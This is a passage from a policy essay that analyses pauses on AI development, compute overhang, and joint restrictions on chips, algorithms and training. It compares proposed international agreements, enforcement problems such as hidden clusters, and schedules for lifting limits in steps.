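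The general point is more certain than the dates. Growth in compute shortens the time for a response even if neither country visibly gains on the other, so inspections that are adequate at the start of a pause can become inadequate later. Algorithmic progress has a similar effect. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calculates in a 2026 essay that a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At the 3.5-fold yearly improvement used earlier, it would take about 22 months. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, but he thinks it is much harder to monitor than chips.

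### What waiting costs

A pause that lowers the risk from AI may do more harm than good, because people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%, since (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

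That compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that the risk falls as safety research progresses, some delay is often best, but usually less than ten years. The best delay is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or when research achieves almost nothing, because waiting doesn't help. The longest delays make sense when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

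In many of the cases he models, Bostrom favors moving quickly to advanced capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In Gan's model, a late pause is dangerous because the lab keeps running a powerful system throughout. The two views are compatible if a closely guarded system with few users has a much lower state hazard than one in general use. A late pause would also make safety research easier, because developers could study the system they plan to release. But a brief late pause works only if the developer is able to stop, and pressure from rivals might be greatest at that point.

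Carlsmith gives weight to future generations too, and he thinks a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years. Not counting AI, he puts the background risk at about 0.75% a year for an individual and 0.1% a year for civilization. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, which he thinks would be easy at first.

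By that standard, Gan's early pause is beneficial even if safety research achieves nothing. It delays the last milestone by 5.2 months, a loss of about 1.1 points even at Bostrom's higher death rate of 2.5% a year, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 points. But if step hazard rises with the square of speed, the same pause raises the risk by almost three points, in addition to the loss from the delay. So for a pause of this length, how danger varies with speed matters more than the loss from waiting.

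Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a permanent stop isn't safe either. Existing technologies such as nuclear weapons carry state hazard, and growth can reduce it by bringing technical solutions sooner and making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Their argument concerns technology as a whole over the long run, so it is a better objection to an indefinite ban than to a pause of a year or two. They also allow for danger that rises more than proportionally with speed, so their argument doesn't support catching up as fast as possible after a pause.

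### Time for society to adapt

Carlsmith also worries that an overhang could harm a civilization that hasn't adapted to the progress that has built up. Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, along with losing the chance to learn from living with weaker AI systems.

In Gan's scenario, at full speed, regulators, companies and the public would have about three months to respond while AI covered the upper half of the capability range. After a three-year pause, they would have 24 days. A legislature that noticed a new kind of accident at the halfway point would hardly have time to hold a hearing before AI reached the top of the range.

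The extra time during the pause only partly makes up for this. Existing models stay in use, so schools, courts and employers can catch up with what those models do. Researchers can study them in depth, and governments can set up inspections and rehearse for emergencies. But nobody can observe how people use, misuse or come to depend on models that don't exist yet. A pause therefore helps more with problems already visible in today's models than with problems that appear only in more capable ones.

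How long the planned work takes also matters. Carlsmith would spend the time mainly on alignment research, much of it done by AI systems, and expects the first few years to be the most valuable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, would instead use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith thinks this would probably take more than a decade if it depended on changing human brains, so limits on chips and algorithms matter much more for such a plan than for a two-year pause.

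Carlsmith doubts that one long pause is the right model. He prefers restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with developers allowed to proceed once they meet the safety standard for the next one. This would preserve time to adapt as capabilities increase, but developers would still be tempted to use the accumulated chips. In Gan's scenario, compute grows 64-fold during a three-year pause. To keep to the original pace afterwards, a lab would at first have to limit capability research to less than 1% of its compute. If it then exceeded that limit and returned to its usual 50%, its research would immediately go eight times as fast.

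## Would restricting several inputs together remove the overhang?

A lab can advance faster than usual after a pause only if some input has grown while its research was stopped. In Gan's scenario, that input is chips. If a rule froze the chips too, the lab would resume with the compute it had when it stopped. Gan finds that a 12-month pause would then delay the last milestone by the full 12 months instead of 5.2, and that progress after the pause would take 18 months, the same as without a pause.

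Whether that is safer depends on how danger varies with speed. The table uses Gan's formulas and again assumes that safety research has no effect and that the risk without a pause is 75%.

| Pause at the start | Chips frozen | Chips growing, step hazard proportional to speed | Chips growing, step hazard rising with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| 24 months | 76% | 65% | 85% |
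| 36 months | 77% | 62% | 95% |

With frozen chips, the pause adds only the small hazard of keeping the first model longer. The freeze gives up the benefit of climbing quickly through the most dangerous levels, but it avoids the near-certain disaster in the bottom right corner. Someone unsure which rule holds might well prefer the freeze, especially for a long pause.

Karnofsky wanted a pause to cover hardware and algorithms for much the same reason. Several groups have since proposed joint restrictions, but most of their proposals leave at least one important input free to grow.

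### A draft agreement between the United States and China

The most detailed text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to be catastrophic. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress for as long as necessary, potentially decades. These are its main limits:

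| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training between 10²² operations and these limits | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
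| Owning a cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites, starting within 120 days |

The main limit is lower than the computation used to train frontier models when it was proposed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Under the limit, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another as large.

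The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would let developers spread a training run over many hidden sites. It restricts work on better chip factories and more efficient AI chips too. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Chips are the main exception, because factories could keep making them as long as inspectors tracked each one to a monitored site. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips at a site were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which would add to the idle stock. A council of the United States and China could limit yearly production to prevent a buildup, but the draft doesn't require it to.

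That choice greatly affects the overhang. The first two rows of the table assume that spending on chips keeps growing at its recent pace, which is doubtful if nobody can train frontier models.

| What happens to chip production | World's stock of compute after five years |
|---|---|
| No limit, and designs keep improving | 98× |
| No limit, but designs stay as they are | 13× |
| The council lets the stock grow by 10% a year | 1.6× |
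| Production stops, and a tenth of the chips fail each year | 0.6× |

Even the last row leaves a very large overhang, because today's chips could support far larger training runs than the limit allows. By the earlier estimate, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, 3,500 times the limit. If the limit were lifted, part of the jump to a run that size would only return developers to where they were before the agreement. But a ban on new chips can't remove this overhang, because a low cap on training creates it as soon as the cap takes effect.

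The rules for changing the limits make tightening easier than loosening. A technical body would test models trained under the limits and propose changes. In an emergency, its head could immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the research bans, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but the draft has no timetable or formula for raising the limits.

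Scher and colleagues leave open the conditions for ending the halt. They suggest a field of alignment research with years of success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. In the 2026 conference version, they link their draft to a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

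### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose what they call a Compute Pause Button, meaning a set of controls that would let governments temporarily stop training runs above some size. The controls act at three points:

- Chips would count their own operations and stop working when they had used up a licensed allowance.
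- A registry would track chips from the factory to their users.
- Governments would limit exports and set production quotas.

The proposed chip quotas are partly modeled on those of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which decides each year how much of certain controlled drugs companies may make. Governments could adjust chip quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed, so compute would accumulate only as fast as the quotas allowed.

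Research on algorithms would stay legal, so an expert panel would use broad tests of capability to revise the training limit as methods improved. If a new model matched an older one's performance with a third of the compute, the panel could cut the limit to a third of its previous level. Such cuts would hold capabilities roughly level, but each new method would add to the overhang. At the 3.5-fold yearly improvement used earlier, the limit would be 43 times lower after three years. If it were then removed, developers could immediately use their best methods at full scale.

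The enforcement technology isn't ready either. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that licensing through chip firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) could work within a year, but a well-funded owner might tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would need several more years of research. A developer might also split a large training run into pieces that each stay below the limit. Google DeepMind has shown that such pieces can work together with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that training used to need.

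### Stopping hardware and advancing through software

Davidson's alternative to Plan A, in his essay for Forethought, would ban new chip factories and new compute, then let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Its main attraction is that it adds no new chips that could speed up an intelligence explosion.

Better algorithms could still accumulate. "Slowly" means that regulators hold progress below its natural pace, by discouraging research or by forbidding people to use its results. Suppose researchers make training 3.5 times as efficient each year, while regulators let developers use only a 1.5-fold improvement per year. After three years, developers would have methods about 13 times as efficient as those they were allowed to use. The freeze on chips would slow research somewhat, but probably not enough to close that gap.

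Davidson sees two main drawbacks to his plan. It gives up the safety advantage of large models that reason in readable text, and algorithms are much easier to steal than chips. To address the risk of theft, he suggests improving security, favoring methods that work only at very large scale, and designing software so closely around the legal projects' hardware that it would run badly anywhere else.

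He isn't sure which path is safer, but he leans towards starting with software because it keeps more options open. If readable reasoning turns out to be essential, governments can allow new data centers later. If they start with hardware and then find that they can't police it, they would have to persuade people to destroy very valuable factories. This argument has merit, but chip factories take years to build, so governments would have to notice the need for more compute well in advance.

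### Dismantling the chip supply chain

A ban on new chips could extend to dismantling the industry that makes them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a milder version, a worldwide moratorium on producing AI compute. It argues that this is feasible because chipmaking is expensive, bulky and fragile, and takes place in only dozens of advanced factories. It adds that the hardware for dangerous AI might not exist yet. This last point is weaker now, because the world's stock of AI compute has more than tripled since the paper appeared in July 2025 if recent growth rates have held.

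The full version would destroy most existing AI chips, the most advanced factories and the machines inside them, and perhaps scatter the teams that know how to build more. It could start with only a few companies. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print top AI chips, using optics from the German company Zeiss. Each machine costs around $200 million, and ASML can already disable it remotely.

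Scher and colleagues considered this route and estimated that a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needs for superintelligence. But they rejected it because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough and that the extra time isn't clearly worth switching off every AI service.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What can still accumulate | How it is meant to end |
|---|---|---|---|
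| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Large training runs, unmonitored clusters, research on algorithms and chip design | Chips, unless the council limits them | The United States and China agree that it is safe to go on |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' Pause Button | Large training runs, chip exports and chip production | Algorithms, and chips within the quota | Governments raise limits and renew licenses |
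| Davidson's software path | New chip factories and new compute | Algorithms that regulators don't let developers use | AI advances slowly, with more hardware later if needed |
| Dismantling the supply chain | Existing chips, factories and machines | Ideas and hidden chips | Companies rebuild the industry over many years |

### Ideas, money and factories

A strict enough joint restriction would remove much of the compute overhang, because nobody can stockpile inputs that don't exist. It is harder to stop knowledge from accumulating. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, without a research ban, their limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about two after two years, and to less than one after three, to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers,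 which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

Limits on compute might slow research by themselves, because researchers couldn't run large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tests this by cataloging past innovations and counting those that researchers could have developed under various caps. It finds that caps may slow progress, but that doubling a cap makes relatively little difference. The innovations' compute needs vary by many factors of ten, so moderately tightening a cap wouldn't stop many of them.

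A direct ban on research would do more, but people could still develop some ideas in secret or in neighboring fields such as neuroscience. Even a remarkably successful ban that cut the yearly improvement in efficiency from 3.5-fold to 1.3-fold would leave methods 14 times as efficient after ten years. Much of that gain would go unused under a strict training limit and would be available when the limit ended.

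AI systems could also help with forbidden research. Scher and colleagues argued that the models available in August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, so their draft agreement concentrates on training. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control inference too, which is harder and more intrusive. AI systems now do part of AI research, so an agreement signed today would need stricter rules than the draft's for running existing models.

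Money can accumulate, but it adds little compute if there are few chips to buy. If companies saved a few years of AI spending and then bid for the same small supply, chip prices would rise much more than the amount of compute they could buy. Savings would matter more once there was time to build new chip factories, since companies could pay for several at once.

Factories for other products are a more likely source of a jump. The draft agreement doesn't restrict the sale of other advanced chips between its members, and some factories that make AI chips also make phone chips. If demand for phones and cars kept growing, chipmakers could expand throughout the halt and then switch some of their capacity to AI chips, though they would still need suitable designs and high-bandwidth memory. None of the four proposals limits power plants either, so the electricity supply for other industries could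 keep growing.

### Why a hidden cluster would matter more

The other weakness is that, with legal training capped at 10²⁴ operations, a secret project could pass every legal lab with surprisingly few chips. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about training speed. They assume less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips, so each H100 works about three times as fast as in the estimate for Colossus 2. The second column gives their views on how hard clusters are to find.

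| H100s in the cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to reach the legal limit | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Below this size, may be quite difficult | 4 months | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 3 × 10²⁷ |

At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $30 million. A cluster of that size has less than a thousandth of the power of Colossus 2. Under the draft agreement, its owner could train a model with 30 times as much compute as any legal newcomer could use, and more than was used for GPT-4. The model would still be far behind the best models from when the halt began, unless algorithms had improved a great deal since then.

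If a dangerous model already exists, a secret group may not need to train anything, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would then have to gather and monitor even small clusters, which may be prohibitively difficult, and that never training such a model would cost far less. A joint restriction therefore does more good if governments adopt it early.

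Freezing or cutting the legal stock of chips makes a hidden cluster more important relative to everyone else. Suppose a secret project holds 1% of the world's original compute, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. If the legal stock had grown 100-fold, as in Plan A's first three years, an open project using all of it would work 100 times as fast as the secret one. With a frozen stock, it would work 10 times as fast. If governments had destroyed 90% of the chips, it would work only about three times as fast, and a secret project with slightly better algorithms might keep up.

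### Why a smaller stock would still slow a collapse

The secret project is no faster in any of these cases. If an intelligence explosion would take a year with all of today's compute, it would take 10 years with 1% of that compute under the square-root rule, or 25 years if each tenfold increase in compute makes research five times faster. Better algorithms would shorten these times. A small stock mainly reduces everyone else's ability to outpace the cheater, which matters less if they can find the cluster and shut it down.

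An open collapse, in which governments abandon the deal and race, would be much slower with a small stock. The same two rules give the following times for an explosion that would take a year with the chips that exist when the deal begins:

| Stock of chips when the deal collapses | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|
| 100 times the original | 2 to 5 weeks |
| The same as the original | 1 year |
| A tenth of the original | 3 to 5 years |

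These figures leave out accumulated algorithms and new chips that would arrive during a race. If the chip factories were intact, new chips could arrive within months. If governments had dismantled the factories, a racing country would have to rebuild them first, and other countries would almost certainly notice the construction. They would have time to check what they had seen, negotiate, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack.

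A frozen stock would also help inspectors, because only better algorithms would then shorten the time they have to catch a cheater.

For this reason, joint restriction does more than shrink the jump. Davidson's reply to Plan A is strongest on this point, though its force depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI already is. He notes that a faster collapse can't make things much worse if the default path is 99% likely to end in extinction, but a buildup of chips could make them far worse if the risk is only 10%.

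### What joint restriction would cost

Each additional restriction needs its own inspectors. Governments could enforce a cap on large runs alone by watching the biggest data centers. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would also have to follow chips through fabrication, memory production, testing and packaging, search for clusters as small as 17 H100s, and check that researchers weren't working on banned topics. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they think monitoring the top researchers is feasible. They estimate that the main hardware companies employ roughly a million people, and they suggest monitoring those companies instead of individual employees.

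How much civilians would lose depends heavily on what happens to existing chips. The draft agreement would keep today's AI services running, though the world would lose the benefits of better ones. Dismantling would end most AI services and could disrupt the supply of phones, computers and cars, because their most advanced chips are made in similar factories. Even a ban on better AI chip designs would be expensive. If efficiency would otherwise have improved by 40% a year, after five years data centers would use more than five times as much electricity for the same work as they would with newer chips.

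Research bans are harder to justify in a free society than limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, and they aren't excited by the prospect. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. PauseAI compares dangerous software to child pornography, which is illegal to make, share or own, but a new training method is much harder to recognize. A broad ban could also stop useful safety research, since many ideas for making models controllable are hard to separate from ideas for making them capable.

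Scher and colleagues concede that the same powers could serve an authoritarian government, although they expect unrestricted development of superintelligence to concentrate power far more. An earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), rates the risks of loss of control, misuse and war under an international halt as low, but the risk of locking in a bad political order as medium. It also lists as drawbacks that a halt is difficult to implement, slows the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy.

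A joint restriction would probably face more opposition than a cap on training, which mainly hurts a few labs. It would also hurt chipmakers, cloud companies, equipment suppliers and universities, along with anyone whose pension depends on shares in those companies. China might object to a freeze on chips in particular, since in Plan A's scenario a freeze at the start of the deal would preserve a tenfold American lead in compute.

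Opposition matters for the overhang because it makes a sudden repeal more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a cap alone has a 30% chance of ending suddenly with a 22-fold jump in compute, while a sudden end to a joint restriction would allow only a 3-fold jump. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, these jumps are about 0.52 and 0.18 units. The joint restriction would need about an 84% chance of sudden repeal for its expected jump to be as large. It could therefore be much more likely to be repealed suddenly and still reduce the expected overhang, provided that it kept the other inputs from growing.

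### Ending a restriction in steps

Governments could also let the overhang build up and release it slowly. The simplest method is to raise the training limit in steps. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and the largest site could perform 3,500 times as many. If regulators triple the limit, compute alone adds about 0.18 units of capability, or four months of normal progress. Eight such steps would close the gap.

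While regulators raise the limit, developers may be adding chips, which widens the gap again. The time until the limit no longer holds anyone back is

years = ln(gap) ÷ [ln(yearly rise in the limit) − ln(yearly growth in compute)]

For a gap of 3,500, this gives:

| How fast the limit rises | Compute frozen | Compute growing 1.5 times a year | Compute growing 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every six months | 3.7 years | 4.6 years | 6.4 years |
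| Triples every year | 7.4 years | 12 years | 45 years |
| Doubles every year | 12 years | 28 years | Never |

A limit on chips therefore makes it far more practical to lift the limit on training gradually. If the number of chips kept growing at its recent pace, regulators who raised the training limit cautiously would fall further behind what the chips made possible every year, and the pressure to scrap the limit would grow with that gap.

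Regulators would also have to account for better algorithms. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient in a year while the compute limit triples, developers get about ten times as much effective compute. The panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could measure how much compute a given level of performance now takes and raise the limit by less to compensate.

Caps on yearly growth work similarly for hardware. If chips were scarce and everything else had accumulated enough for a 22-fold increase, letting the chip stock grow by at most 30% a year would spread that increase over almost 12 years. The council in the draft agreement could impose such a cap, as could the Pause Button's quotas. A cap that governments adopt before a pause and keep afterwards may be the easiest to defend, because nobody has to impose a new rule just as companies expect restrictions to end.

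After lifting a ban on data centers, governments could issue a limited number of permits each year. If companies had 10 gigawatts of sites ready and regulators allowed 2 gigawatts a year, the sites would open over five years. Regulators could also favor sites whose slow network links make them poor for training. For existing chips, the Pause Button's licenses could serve the same purpose. A regulator could raise each chip's allowance every few months, although it would have to check that owners weren't pooling many small allowances for one huge training run.

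If models were tested before each step, the pace could depend on the results. Under the draft agreement, the technical body could test models trained below the limit, and inspectors could stop a run that showed worrying behavior. Smaller steps make such tests more useful, because a model is more likely to resemble one trained with a third of its compute than one trained with 1/3,500 of it. But tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want a substantial safety margin, and don't think tests should replace the compute limit.

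### When governments lose control of the timetable

Steps, quotas and permits depend on enforcement. If an agreement collapses, its timetable for lifting the limit no longer applies, and developers can use whatever they have. A collapse on the day before the first step would release the entire 3,500-fold gap. Steps already taken would reduce the gap. With a frozen stock and a limit that triples every six months, it would be about 43-fold after two years. Governments therefore have some reason to begin raising a very low limit before the agreement shows signs of failing.

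Physical limits last longer than legal ones. Even after a chip quota is repealed, developers would need months to replace slow links across a large site and years to build a new chip factory. A government worried that restrictions will collapse should therefore prefer ones that take time to undo, while one that expects an orderly end can rely more on training limits, which are cheaper and easier to adjust.

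Lifting the restrictions gradually does little about evasion, since people running a secret project wouldn't wait for the next step. It may help slightly by letting legal developers regain their lead. But each increase in the legal stock of chips gives cheats more to divert and inspectors more to monitor.

The draft agreement requires a country that withdraws openly to give 12 months' notice. During that year, the country would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it complied, it would have almost nothing left to make a jump with. A country leaving in order to race would have a strong incentive to refuse, and the other members would then have to choose between sanctions, sabotage or force and letting it go ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built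 nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The veto could make such a departure more likely. If American regulators became convinced that the next step was safe but China disagreed, the limit would stay where it was, however good the evidence. The draft would then leave the United States only two choices, to wait or to withdraw. The two countries could instead agree at the start that limits would rise when models passed specified tests, unless both voted to stop. This would give an impatient government less reason to leave, but it would also make stopping harder if the tests turned out to be wrong.
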